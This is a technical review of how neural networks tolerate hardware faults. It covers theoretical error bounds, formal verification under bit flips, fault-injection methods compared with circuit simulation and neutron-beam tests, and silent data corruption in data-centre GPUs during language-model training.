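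The two figures differ by a factor of 10 here, and this factor grows with the square root of the number of inputs. If the random errors follow a normal distribution, an output error of 1 is ten standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 10⁻²³. A probabilistic guarantee can therefore be much tighter than a worst-case one, but it usually assumes that the weight errors are independent. If a drifting reference voltage raises every weight by 0.01, the errors are not independent and the output is off by 1.

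### Early sensitivity analysis

*Sensitivity of Feedforward Neural Networks to Weight Errors* (Stevenson, Winter and Widrow, 1990) studies networks of threshold neurons, which output +1 or −1 depending on the sign of their weighted input sum. It approximates the probability that an output has the wrong sign when all weights have random errors of a given relative size. This probability rises with the size of the errors and the number of layers. It hardly depends on the number of neurons per layer or weights per neuron, as long as both are large.

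A geometric argument shows why. The neuron's weights define a plane, and its output depends on which side of the plane the input lies. A random error whose length is a fraction $r$ of the length of the weight vector tilts this plane by an angle of about $\arctan r$, and a random input falls between the old and new planes with probability $\arctan(r)/\pi$. For $r = 0.1$ this is 3.2%, however many weights the neuron has. Neurons in later layers also receive some wrong inputs. If the weights are random and the layers wide, the share of wrong outputs in layer $l$ is

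$$p_l = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{1-2p_{l-1}}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right), \qquad p_0 = 0$$

which gives 12% in the second layer and 23% in the third.

These are averages over random inputs, and they assume that every weight has a modest error. A flipped exponent bit violates this assumption by making one weight so large that the neuron's output depends only on that weight's input. The output is then wrong about half the time.

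### Worst-case bounds

In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui start with a network that has one hidden layer, whose neurons output values between 0 and 1. Suppose the trained network is never more than ε′ away from the function it should compute, and the application allows an error of ε. If $w_m$ is the largest weight between the hidden layer and the output, the network tolerates any $N_{\text{fail}}$ crashed neurons (neurons that output 0) as long as

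$$N_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{w_m}$$

The bound holds because each crash changes the output by at most $w_m$, so the allowed crashes together change it by at most $\varepsilon - \varepsilon'$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\varepsilon' = 0.04$ and $w_m = 0.01$, the network tolerates six crashes. A seventh pushes the error past $\varepsilon$ only if all the crashed neurons have nearly the largest weight, are almost fully on, and push the output further in the direction in which it was already wrong. Most sets of seven crashes will therefore keep the error within $\varepsilon$, but we can't use the bound to identify them.

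A neuron that sends arbitrary values is more dangerous than one that crashes. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call such neurons Byzantine, a term from distributed computing, and show that no network can tolerate even one of them if there is no limit on what it can send. They therefore introduce a limit, $C$. Let the network have $L$ hidden layers, with $N_l$ neurons in layer $l$, of which $f_l$ are faulty, and let $w_m^{(l)}$ be the largest weight entering that layer. Then the faults change the output by at most

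$$C \sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l\, w_m^{(L+1)} \prod_{l'=l+1}^{L} K\,(N_{l'} - f_{l'})\, w_m^{(l')}$$

Here $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, the largest factor by which it can scale a change in its input. It is 1 for ReLU and ¼ for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The proof follows an error through the network. Each healthy neuron in the next layer receives the error multiplied by at most $w_m$, scales it by at most $K$, and passes it on, as do all the other neurons in its layer.

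In a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, no weight above 0.1 and $C = 1$, one faulty neuron in the last hidden layer can move the output by at most 0.1. An error from a faulty neuron in the first hidden layer passes through two more hidden layers, each of which can multiply it by $K$ × 100 × 0.1. The bound is then 10 with $K = 1$ and 0.625 with $K = ¼$. It grows exponentially with the number of layers an error has to cross, unless the weights are small enough for each layer to shrink the error.

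A companion paper, *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017), finds the same dependence on $K$ in average situations and concludes that networks with gentler activation functions are more robust. It also cautions that a network needs a high enough $K$ to learn, but doesn't establish how high. A gentler function helps only if training doesn't compensate with larger weights. If we halve the slope and double the weights entering each layer, neither the function the network computes nor the bound changes.

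*When Neurons Fail* defines the limit $C$ as the largest value a faulty neuron can send, but the bound requires the largest deviation from the healthy value. A neuron that should send 1 but sends $-C$ is off by $C + 1$.

The result extends to weight faults. If a weight is off by $d$ and its input is $y$, the neuron's sum is off by $dy$ and its output by at most $K|dy|$, so the fault is no worse than a faulty neuron whose output is off by that amount. In an 8-bit format that covers −2 to 2, $d$ is at most 2 and the bound can be useful. After an exponent-bit flip, $d$ can be about 10³⁸, which makes the bound too large to be useful unless the network caps the outputs of its neurons.

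These bounds don't require the faults to be independent, because they assume the worst placement of the faults. They do require the number of faults in each layer, $f_l$. A defect in a circuit that serves a whole layer makes $f_l$ equal to $N_l$, which few designers would have assumed.

### Random crashes in wide networks

El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider the average case instead of the worst case, assuming that neurons crash independently with probability $p$. Running the network once for every set of neurons that might crash would let us calculate the average output error exactly, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ such sets. They prove that even approximating the average to within a constant is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

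They avoid this problem by restricting the networks. Crashes must be rare, with $p$ at most about 10⁻³, and each layer must have at least about 100 neurons. The network must also approach a continuous limit as it gets wider, so that neighbouring neurons compute similar functions and adding neurons refines the same structure, much as a higher resolution refines a picture.

Suppose a network outputs the average of $n$ neurons that all have the value 1. Crashes lower the output by $p$ on average, with a variance of about $p/n$. If the network instead copies the first neuron, the average drop is still $p$, but the variance is about $p$ and adding neurons doesn't reduce it. With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the first network is typically off by about 0.001, while the second is exactly right 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise loses its whole output.

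For a general network, let $\xi_i$ be 0 if neuron $i$ works and 1 if it crashes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat $\xi_i$ as a dial that can take any value in between, and expand the output $y$ around the healthy state. For crashes in one layer, the output error $\Delta$ then has approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] \approx p\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial \xi_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\Delta] \approx p\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial \xi_i}\right)^2$$

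In the continuous limit, each derivative is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so the variance falls as $1/n$, as in the averaging example. Evaluating the formulas takes about as long as running the network once.

The approximation leaves out terms of up to $D r^2$ in the mean and $D r^3$ in the variance, where $r = p + 1/n$ and $D$ measures how steep and how sharply curved the network's response is. In the averaging example, the estimated variance is 10⁻⁶ and $r^3$ is 8 × 10⁻⁹. The neglected variance term is therefore at most about 1% of the estimate if $D$ is about 1, but could be eight times the estimate if $D$ is 1,000. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its curvature is infinite, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion fails for it. The guarantee therefore does not cover a large share of practical image classifiers.

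Once the mean and variance are known, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a large error:

$$P(\Delta \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\Delta]}{(\varepsilon - \mathbb{E}[\Delta])^2}$$

If the output error has a mean and standard deviation of 0.001, the probability that it exceeds ε = 0.011 is at most 1%. To reduce this probability, designers can run several copies of the network and take the median output, which is far off only if about half the copies are. For example, if each of 20 copies has a 10% probability of exceeding the limit, the probability that at least half of them exceed it is about 7 in a million. In a test on handwritten digits, El-Mhamdi and colleagues needed 20 copies of a network with 500 neurons in its first layer for ε = 0.009 and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but copies on one chip may not.

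The variance formula also seems useful for comparing networks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained digit classifiers with ten different amounts of dropout and ranked them by several measures. The variance formula put 3.6% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 25% to 32% for an older bound based on the size of the weight tables. The formula for the mean got 41% wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

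A crash only removes a neuron's weights, which is milder than flipping an exponent bit. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for networks that depend on a few critical weights, such as NASA's aircraft controller or the language models with super weights. These networks are more like the one that copies a single neuron than the one that averages.

### Certified limits on weight changes

*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng et al., 2020) instead takes one trained network and one input, and calculates how far the weights can move before the decision might change. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai et al., 2021) analyses how weight changes affect the lead of one class over another, and uses the analysis to design a training loss.

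The calculation is easy for a single layer. Suppose a classifier with 100 inputs equal to 1 gives "car" a lead of 1.2 over "truck". If every weight can move by up to $e$, the score for "car" can fall by $100e$ while the score for "truck" rises by $100e$. The lead shrinks by at most $200e$, so the decision cannot change if $200e < 1.2$, or $e < 0.006$. In deeper networks, the method has to compute lower and upper limits for each neuron layer by layer, and these limits usually become looser with depth.

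A certificate of this kind works well for rounding errors, which are small and affect every weight, but poorly for bit flips. In the 8-bit format from −2 to 2, even the smallest flip moves a weight by 0.016, which exceeds the certificate's limit of 0.006, so the certificate covers no flips. But this limit greatly understates the network's tolerance of single flips. If only one weight is faulty, this classifier tolerates any change below 1.2, which includes a flip of any bit except the top one.

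### Formal verification under bit flips

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, check the flips directly. They have attackers in mind, but a proof that covers every possible flip holds whatever causes the flip. Their tool, BFAVerifier, allows one faulty weight or bias at a time, with up to four flipped bits, and works as follows:

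1. Replace the parameter with a range that contains every value the flips could give it. For example, a 4-bit weight of −1 can become 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool treats positive and negative values separately, so it checks the value 7 and the range from −5 to −2.
2. Calculate limits on every neuron's output for all inputs in a chosen region and all weights in the range. If the required property holds throughout, the parameter is safe.
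3. If the limits are too loose to decide, split the range in half and try again.
4. Pass any parameters that remain undecided to an exact solver, which either finds an input and a flip that break the property, proves that none exist, or runs out of time.

On samples of parameters from 8-bit networks, checking each combination of flips separately took about 488 GPU-hours, while working with ranges took about 15.

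Zhang and colleagues allowed an hour for each task, which consisted of one network, one input region or safety property, and one maximum number of flipped bits. The table shows their results when any parameter in the network could be the faulty one. For the small digit classifiers, it covers only the setting with 8-bit weights, unaltered images and one flip.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful fault found | No answer | Average time for steps 1 to 3 |
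|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifiers | 8,280 to 52,460 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 | 0.5 to 6 minutes |
| Digit classifier, three hidden layers of 100 | 109,700 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 | 12 to 34 minutes |
| Digit classifier, five hidden layers of 100 | 129,900 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 | 12 to 34 minutes |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 | about 6 minutes |

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its networks recommend whether and how sharply to turn. Zhang and colleagues tested each network only on safety properties they had already proved for its fault-free version. In 133 of 165 tasks, a fault in one parameter was enough to break the property. The tasks overlap, because a network that fails with one bit flip also fails when up to four are allowed, but the result is still worrying. For every property, the range method alone proved that faults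 in at least 98% of the parameters, on average, were harmless. As in the injection experiments, a few faults cause nearly all the damage, but here the solver finds them systematically.

Network size doesn't reliably predict the outcome. Among the small digit classifiers, one with three hidden layers of 50 neurons passed all 20 tasks, while one with five such layers failed all 20.

The proofs for digits are also narrow, covering only 20 images per network, either unaltered or with small changes to the pixels. For networks of up to 6.06 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues tested only a sample of parameters with the range method, at most about 1,100 per network. The method proved 95% to 99% of the sampled parameters safe, depending on the setting. This is useful for deciding what to protect, but a proof that a network is safe from single faults must cover all of its parameters.

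Hardware can easily violate two of the method's assumptions. The first is that only one parameter is faulty. Allowing two faults in the network with 129,900 parameters would mean checking 8.4 billion pairs, and Zhang and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to do this to future work. The second is that the weights are integers. The method could in principle handle floating-point weights, but Zhang and colleagues think it makes more sense to demonstrate that such networks are vulnerable than to look for a proof that will rarely exist.

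Faster computers alone may not remove the limit on the number of faults. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) considers networks in which every parameter can lie anywhere in a narrow range, and asks whether some combination of values produces a forbidden output. Answering this question is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete problems. The question is this hard even for networks with no nonlinear function, although for those networks it is easy when the weights are fixed.

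The difficulty comes from multiplying unknown weights. A chain of two linear neurons outputs $w_2 w_1 x$, so if both weights are uncertain, the verifier must handle a product of unknowns. No such product arises when only one weight is faulty. Wurm's theorem doesn't apply directly to bit flips, because a flipped weight can take only finitely many values. Zhang and colleagues classify the bit-flip problem as NP-complete. Both results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a quick proof for a particular network.

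### Learning a tolerant network from examples

The results so far concern networks that are already trained. In *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning*, Wu, Wang and Grama (2024) study how many training examples it takes to find a network that will work well despite faults. They build on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner must pick, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose average loss is within ε of the best in its class. They replace the ordinary loss with the loss after a fault.

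The number of examples depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. For yes-or-no models and random faults from a known distribution, the number needed is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. This is the same as in ordinary learning without faults. The reason is that a model with random faults behaves on average like a mixture of models from the same class, and mixing models doesn't make the class any better at fitting random noise, which is what drives the number of examples up.

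With adversarial faults, by contrast, an opponent sees the input and chooses the worst of $B$ possible faulty versions of the model. Wu and colleagues construct a class with a VC dimension of only 1 for which the number of examples needed for learning grows in proportion to $B$. There are $3B$ possible inputs, and the correct answer is always no. Each model has its own set of $B$ inputs on which a fault can make it output yes. Only $2B$ of the inputs occur in the data, so the best model is the one whose vulnerable inputs are the $B$ that never occur. To find it, the learner must identify the missing inputs, but $B$ examples cover at most half of the inputs that do occur.

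A network with 800 million possible single-bit flips would have a $B$ of 800 million. The growth with $B$ is a worst case, though, and some kinds of fault are much easier to handle. If an adversary can delete any set of connections in a network of threshold neurons, the number of possible sets is exponential in the size of the network, but Wu and colleagues show that the number of examples grows only polynomially.

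The assumption about random faults that is most likely to fail in practice is that the designers know the faults' distribution. If they know only that it is one of $B$ candidates, and want a model that can handle the worst of them, the upper bound that Wu and colleagues prove grows with the square of $B$. The theory also guarantees only a model close to the best in its class, so if every network of the chosen design fails badly under the faults, the learner can meet the guarantee with a bad network.

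### The bounds start from the trained network

Suppose a network should compute $g(x)$ but training produced $f_W(x)$, and damage $U$ turns it into $f_{W+U}(x)$. Then

$$\|f_{W+U}(x) - g(x)\| \;\le\; \|f_W(x) - g(x)\| \;+\; \|f_{W+U}(x) - f_W(x)\|$$

Sensitivity analysis, the formulas for random crashes and certified limits on weight changes all concern the second term on the right. They compare the faulty network's output with the trained network's output rather than with the correct output.

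*When Neurons Fail* includes the first term but assumes that it is at most ε′ on every input. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out that in machine learning the desired function is known only at the training examples. Engineers can measure ε′ on a test set, but they can't establish it for unlabelled inputs.

Wu and colleagues measure loss against the correct labels, so their theory covers both terms, but only on average and only if the inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the training data. A network trained on few examples of cyclists at dusk can have a low average loss and still miss most cyclists at dusk.

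The ACAS Xu proofs come closest to what a safety engineer would want, because the properties are written requirements that don't depend on what the network learned. For the digit classifiers, the required answer is the class that the fault-free network chose. If that network misclassified a 7 as a 1, a successful proof would guarantee that the output would stay 1 whichever single parameter failed.

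## Do injected weight faults match the way hardware fails?

Most fault models for neural networks start with an incorrect weight. But a chip also contains arithmetic circuits, controllers and wires, and faults in these can have effects that no incorrect weight would produce.

### Where a fault can start

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, designed for a neural network's multiplications and additions. It copies weights from main memory into a small on-chip buffer, then sends them to its multipliers together with the inputs. Each multiplier's products are added to a running sum. The accelerator then applies the nonlinear function and writes the outputs back to memory. Control logic determines which weight is multiplied by which input, and when. Between these steps, values are stored in flip-flops, small circuits that hold one bit each.

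In 2020, He, Balaprakash and Li worked out in *FIdelity* what happens when a particle strike or voltage dip flips one of these bits in NVDLA, an accelerator whose design Nvidia has published.

| What the flip-flop holds | Share of flip-flops | Outputs a flip can corrupt | Could a wrong weight have the same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on its way into the buffer | 4.8% | All that use the weight | Yes |
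| Weight between buffer and multiplier | 21.6% | Up to 16 | Only if the weight is wrong for some outputs and right for others |
| Input on its way into the buffer | 2.5% | All that use the input | No |
| Input between buffer and multiplier | 16.2% | 16 | No |
| Running sum or output | 37.9% | 1 | No |
| Local control signal | 5.7% | 1 | No |
| Global control signal | 11.3% | Most or all, or the chip hangs | No |

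About a quarter of the flip-flops hold weights, but only faults in the first row of these behave like the usual injected fault, where a weight is wrong everywhere the layer uses it.

The table leaves out memory cells, which far outnumber flip-flops. *FTT-NAS* (Ning, Ge and colleagues, 2020) notes that an unprotected memory cell usually also suffers more particle-induced flips than a flip-flop. He and colleagues assume 600 flips per megabyte of flip-flops in 10⁹ hours. If memory had the same rate, 25 million 32-bit weights (100 megabytes) would suffer 60,000 flips in that time, about 1,900 of them in a top exponent bit. By comparison, He and colleagues estimate that flips in all of NVDLA's flip-flops would make the object detector Yolo fail 9.5 times in the same period.

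Without memory protection, wrong weights are probably the main danger. Error-correcting memory repairs nearly all single-bit flips, so most of the remaining danger comes from the logic circuits. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* that once codes protect all the buffers, the bits held in the arithmetic circuits limit reliability.

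Faults in logic and faults in weights also leave different patterns of wrong outputs. A layer usually processes many inputs at once, such as the positions in an image or the tokens of a text. If each row of a table $X$ holds one of these inputs, the layer computes $Y = XW$ before it adds the biases. When the weight $W_{ij}$ is off by $d$, the result changes by

$$\Delta Y_{tj} = d\,X_{ti}$$

in every row $t$, and nothing outside column $j$ changes. If three rows have the values 1, 2 and 0 in column $i$ of $X$, and $d = 0.5$, the errors are 0.5, 1 and 0. One wrong weight can therefore corrupt a column, but not a row or a rectangular block. Several wrong weights can corrupt several columns, but they normally affect all the rows. A control fault can wipe out a block of rows and leave the others intact.

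Ning and colleagues sort hardware faults into weight faults and feature faults, which are errors in the values that neurons compute. Bit flips in the weight buffer and damaged cells in memristive chips count as weight faults. Bit flips in the output buffer and faults in arithmetic circuits count as feature faults.

Ning and colleagues acknowledge that some faults fit neither category. They leave out control units and all other chips in the system, and they consider timing errors and faults in the wiring of programmable chips hard to express as changes to a network. For these faults, they suggest testing on real hardware. A wrong value on a wire can look like a weight fault if the wire is carrying a weight, but a wrong value on a wire that carries addresses or control signals can cause almost any error.

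Programmable chips (FPGAs) also have a configuration memory that determines what their circuits do. A bit flip there can make an adder give wrong results until the device reloads its configuration, even when every weight in memory is correct. A convolution with 3 × 3 filters and 64 input channels needs about 576 additions to compute one output. If each addition has its own adder, the output is about 576 times as likely to be wrong as the result of a single adder.

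### Software injection against circuit simulation

*Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* (Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues, 2021) compares four ways of injecting faults. Like Ruospo's later survey, it rates radiation tests as the most realistic. Simulation of the chip's circuits comes second, and injection on a physical platform, such as a GPU running the network, is rated no more realistic than injection in software. Radiation tests are also the most expensive. Software injection is cheap, and so is circuit simulation if the chip's design is available, but the simulation is very slow. These ratings are experienced researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but others have since measured some of the differences.

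He and colleagues simulated NVDLA's circuits with 10,000 faults in each of six network layers. Of the 60,000 faults, 9,956 produced wrong outputs and 72 made the chip hang. The rest had no effect. He and colleagues then tried to reproduce the harmful faults in software, using rules they derived from the chip's design. For all 8,262 harmful faults in the data path, the software gave exactly the same wrong outputs as the circuit simulation.

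The usual method, flipping single bits in the values that software can see, underestimated the accelerator's failure rate by up to 25 times. Control logic probably explains much of this gap, because a fault in an active global control signal is almost always fatal. Only about 9.5% of such faults were masked in the circuit simulations. If 1% of flips elsewhere cause a failure, 100 random flips across the chip would cause about 0.9 failures through the other flip-flops and up to 11.3 through global control. An experiment without control faults could therefore miss more than nine tenths of the failures.

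This also affects how to read the low error rates in other studies. Li and colleagues compiled estimates for image classifiers and driving networks in which roughly 0.1% to 1.6% of transient errors changed the network's answer. Most of these estimates come from errors in neuron outputs. He and colleagues criticise the original 2017 study by Li's group for assuming that control faults have little impact. The percentages are evidence that networks absorb many small errors, but they are not failure rates for a chip.

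NVDLA is a fairly simple accelerator. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a much more complicated chip, a data-centre GPU of the kind that runs large language models. They held one internal wire at a time at 0 or 1, as a permanent defect might, and ran 63 small programs that add or multiply numbers or tables of numbers. This took over three million simulator hours. About 25,000 cases ended in silent data corruption and 28,000 in an alarm or a hang.

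The silent cases produced about 600 million wrong values. About 51% were zero, 48% were other finite numbers, and 1% were infinite or "not a number". Among the nonzero finite values, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value by a single bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. The wrong values also formed regular patterns, such as repeating every 8 or 16 addresses, because the GPU runs its threads in groups of 32 that share circuits.

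Random single-bit flips therefore overstate how often these defects produce enormous values, because the flips hit the top exponent bit as often as any other. They also understate how many values the defects corrupt and how closely the wrong values cluster. For example, control faults in the simulated GPU often corrupted between 20% and 75% of one processor block's output.

The share of zeros depends partly on the experiment, because the output memory contained zeros at the start and a calculation that never ran left a zero there. In a real program, the memory might contain old results. A single control fault can also produce thousands of wrong values, so the percentages are shares of wrong values, not of faults.

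Tung and colleagues also simplify the physics by modeling stuck wires but not signals that arrive slightly late, although they cite research that identifies marginal timing as the major source of silent corruption in CPUs. They argue that timing errors would spread along the same circuit paths as errors from stuck wires and leave similar patterns. Similar patterns are plausible, but a timing error may occur only when the chip is hot or busy.

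### Neutron beams

Radiation tests don't require guessing where faults start, because the particles hit whatever is in the beam. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed two Nvidia GPUs to neutron beams in Britain and the United States while the GPUs ran image networks. The beams delivered hundreds of millions of times as many neutrons as naturally reach sea level, so the tests amounted to more than 380,000 years of ordinary operation. Errors were still rare enough that two would seldom affect the same run.

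Crashes and hangs were more common than silent errors in every network tested. Injecting weight faults in software rarely causes a crash or hang, since a wrong weight does not usually stop a program.

The GPUs also ran plain matrix multiplications, and Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues sorted the wrong results by shape. Errors affected a single number, a row or column, a rectangular block, or scattered numbers. One neutron usually corrupted more than one number. Block errors arose when a fault disturbed the scheduling of many threads. They were potentially the most harmful to networks, and error-correcting memory did not prevent them.

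To reproduce the results in software, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected four kinds of fault into YOLOv3, a later version of Yolo: a flipped bit in the result of one instruction, a random value in place of that result, random values in all 32 threads of a group, and zeros in all 32 threads. They call an error critical if it changes what the network detects. The approximate figures below are calculated from ratios they give.

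| Source of errors | Critical share, 16-bit | Critical share, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |
| Single bit flip | about 7% | about 3% |
| Random value in one thread | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random values in 32 threads | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| All four injected kinds combined | about 24% | about 27% |

The combination came very close to the beam results, while single bit flips produced a critical share 3.5 times lower than the combination's in the 16-bit version and 8.7 times lower in the 32-bit version. The close match is a little less impressive than it looks, because Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran the injections on images chosen because the beam had already caused critical errors on them, which probably raised the critical share. This choice matters less for the comparison between fault models, because every fault model was tested on the same images.

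The single flips in this experiment also changed the results of instructions, not stored weights. A flipped weight would corrupt a whole column, which might be more damaging than one wrong result. The beam tests are therefore strong evidence against the single-flip model for logic, but only indirect evidence against weight injection. They provide even less evidence about weights in main memory, because the beam was narrow enough to miss the memory chips on the older GPU and error correction stayed on throughout the tests of the newer one.

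Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues report that error correction lowered the rate of silent errors by 21% for YOLOv1 and by 13.6% for Faster R-CNN, another object detector. The share of those errors that were critical rose from 8% to 61% for YOLOv1 and from 5% to 25% for Faster R-CNN. Taken literally, these numbers mean that error correction made critical errors six times as frequent in YOLOv1, which is hard to believe. If the rates instead fell *to* 21% and 13.6% of their earlier level, critical errors would have risen by about 60% in YOLOv1 and fallen by about a third in Faster R-CNN. That fits much better with their conclusion that error correction removes mainly harmless errors.

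### Defective processors in data centres

Silent errors can come from defective processors as well as particle strikes. Google, Meta and Alibaba have reported processors in their data centres that sometimes calculate wrongly without signalling an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from 2021 and 2023 that trace such errors to defects that are specific to individual devices and appear only at certain loads or temperatures.

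Whether a defect causes an error also depends on the program and its data. A defect in a multiplier does not affect an addition, and a wire stuck at 0 does no harm when it should be carrying a 0. In one of the test programs that Tung and colleagues used, only 1,507 of 6,925 candidate fault sites could influence the result. A defective processor may therefore repeat the same error whenever it processes the same numbers under the same conditions, and work correctly otherwise. The usual bit error rate does not depend on the program or its data.

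Some field evidence supports simple fault models. According to Tung and colleagues, between 72% and 98% of the bit-flip errors in Alibaba's CPU data involved a single bit. The single-flip model is therefore reasonable for the results of CPU calculations, although it fits the simulated GPU badly.

Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon, studied 15 nodes (machines with several accelerators each) that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They trained the same language model on a defective node and a healthy one at the same time, using software that made healthy nodes produce identical results, bit for bit, so any difference had to come from the defect. After each block of calculations, they compared the results and overwrote the defective node's values with the correct ones to keep one error from causing others.

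Error rates varied enormously between nodes. On the worst node, an average of 2.9% of the values from the attention layers were wrong in the forward pass. On another, the only errors were in one type of calculation, at a rate of about 7 in 10¹⁵. Three nodes made no errors in this experiment, but in a second experiment with twice as many layers, they produced slightly wrong gradients, the values used to update each weight. A node that makes no errors on one workload can therefore still make them on another.

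Errors also came in bursts. Two of the nodes made far more of them in the first few training steps, probably because the system was busiest then. Some errors were huge. At one node's worst step, the wrong values were off by an average of about 10¹³ times the correct value, although correct values close to zero can inflate this ratio. A low average error rate would describe any of these nodes poorly.

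These nodes had already failed a screening test, so they cannot show how common such defects are. But Ma and colleagues confirm that some worked properly at first and began to fail only after customers had used them for training, so screening new hardware is not enough.

### Errors that end up in the trained weights

According to Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training its language model Llama 3. Tung and colleagues report that silent data corruption caused 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions. The two figures imply about 430 unexpected GPU interruptions in total, or eight a day, nearly all of them from visible failures. With 16,000 GPUs running throughout, six events correspond to about 290 per 10⁹ GPU-hours. This rate is probably an underestimate because it includes only the corruption that somebody noticed. Google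 estimated that silent data corruption occurred once every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

The effect on the finished model is less clear. In the single-step tests by Ma and colleagues, the gradient error never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's size, even on the worst node. Over longer runs, the loss stayed similar but the weights drifted from those on the healthy node. When they fine-tuned existing models, most defective nodes gave results similar to the healthy one. A few caused sudden jumps in the loss, which in some cases ruined the weights completely.

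Injecting faults into a trained network cannot represent a hardware fault that occurs during training, because that fault has already affected the learned weights. If a later test uses the damaged network as its fault-free reference, it will count the network's mistakes as correct behaviour. Majority voting would not help either, because every copy has the same weights, so a random fault in one machine has become a systematic fault in the product.

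### Hardware that does produce weight faults

Some hardware does fail by corrupting weights, as injected faults assume. The clearest case is a chip that keeps its weights in memory without error correction, as many small, cheap devices may do. Ning and colleagues cite measurements showing that independent random bit flips describe the errors in real on-chip memory well. The same model suits memory deliberately run below its safe voltage, which Stutz and colleagues studied, provided the pattern of weak cells is realistic.

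Injected weight faults match failures in memristive chips even more closely. These chips store each weight as the electrical resistance of a cell and multiply by passing a current through that cell, so a cell stuck at one resistance leaves its weight stuck at one value. Ordinary error-correcting codes are hard to apply because the chip never reads the weights out one by one.

Stuck cells are common. Ning and colleagues cite one fabricated device in which more than 10% of the cells were stuck. In their simulations, the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 fell from 94.7% to 17.8% when 8% of its weights were stuck. Training with injected faults raised the damaged network's accuracy to 60.8%. They also used an automated search under the same faults to choose a network structure. The resulting network reached 69.6%, and a wider version reached 79.3%.

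Ning and colleagues report that 9.04% of cells in the fabricated device were stuck in the state that gives a weight its largest size, and 1.75% in the state that makes it zero. Their simulations reverse these proportions, with 6.7% of weights stuck at zero and 1.3% at the largest size. The reason may just be that different papers name the two states differently. But if the device description is right, the simulations mostly used the milder fault, weights stuck at zero, and real chips would do worse.

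Simple fault models are also practical. Injecting faults in software doesn't require the chip design, which manufacturers rarely share, and the same test works on any network. Detailed simulation often takes too long. Fernandes dos Santos et al. cite an estimate of 480,000 hours, or 55 years, to evaluate a single configuration of matrix multiplication at the circuit level. He et al. estimate that a statistically sound comparison for NVDLA would take over 100 million processor hours.

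These costs are a good reason to inject faults in software, but they don't justify injecting only single bit flips. Three groups propose injecting more realistic error patterns in software. He and colleagues derive the patterns from a high-level description of the chip's design, while Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues and Tung and colleagues take them from circuit simulations. The experiments remain fast, although researchers first have to obtain the patterns for each type of chip. Ruospo and colleagues point out that even the more detailed methods have mostly covered stuck and flipped bits. Delayed signals, broken wires and short circuits between neighbouring wires remain largely unexplored.

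### When a harsh fault model is conservative

A common defence of unrealistic fault models is that they are harsher than reality, so a network that tolerates the modelled faults will also tolerate real ones. This holds if the model includes the real faults. For example, a proof that covers every possible value of any one weight covers any fault confined to one weight. Similarly, a network that tolerates random defects in a memristive chip should cope at least as well when the manufacturer can locate the defects on each chip and retrain around them.

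Testing at a higher bit error rate than the hardware produces is usually conservative too, provided the injected faults follow the same pattern as real ones. A network that works with 10,000 random flips will probably work with 100, though a single flip in a critical weight can do more harm than thousands elsewhere. Testing enough random patterns will show how often that happens.

Testing a network against severe weight faults does not show that it can survive other kinds of hardware fault. Suppose a network caps its neuron outputs at 5 and therefore survives a weight of 10³⁸. The cap does nothing against a control fault that sets half of a layer's outputs to zero, because zero is within the normal range. In experiments by He and colleagues, a network's final answer was correct only about 15% of the time when about 10% of a layer's outputs were wrong.

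The wrong fault model can also make a protective method look better than it is. Li and colleagues describe a detector that raises an alarm when a neuron's output is more than 10% outside its normal range. In tests with single bit flips in floating-point networks, it caught 92.5% of the harmful faults. It would miss any fault that produces only zeros, and zeros made up half of the wrong values in the simulated GPU. A small number of zeros is often harmless. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues set the results of 32 threads to zero, only 4% of the faults changed the output of the 32-bit YOLOv3. That result may not hold when a fault zeroes most of a processor block's output.

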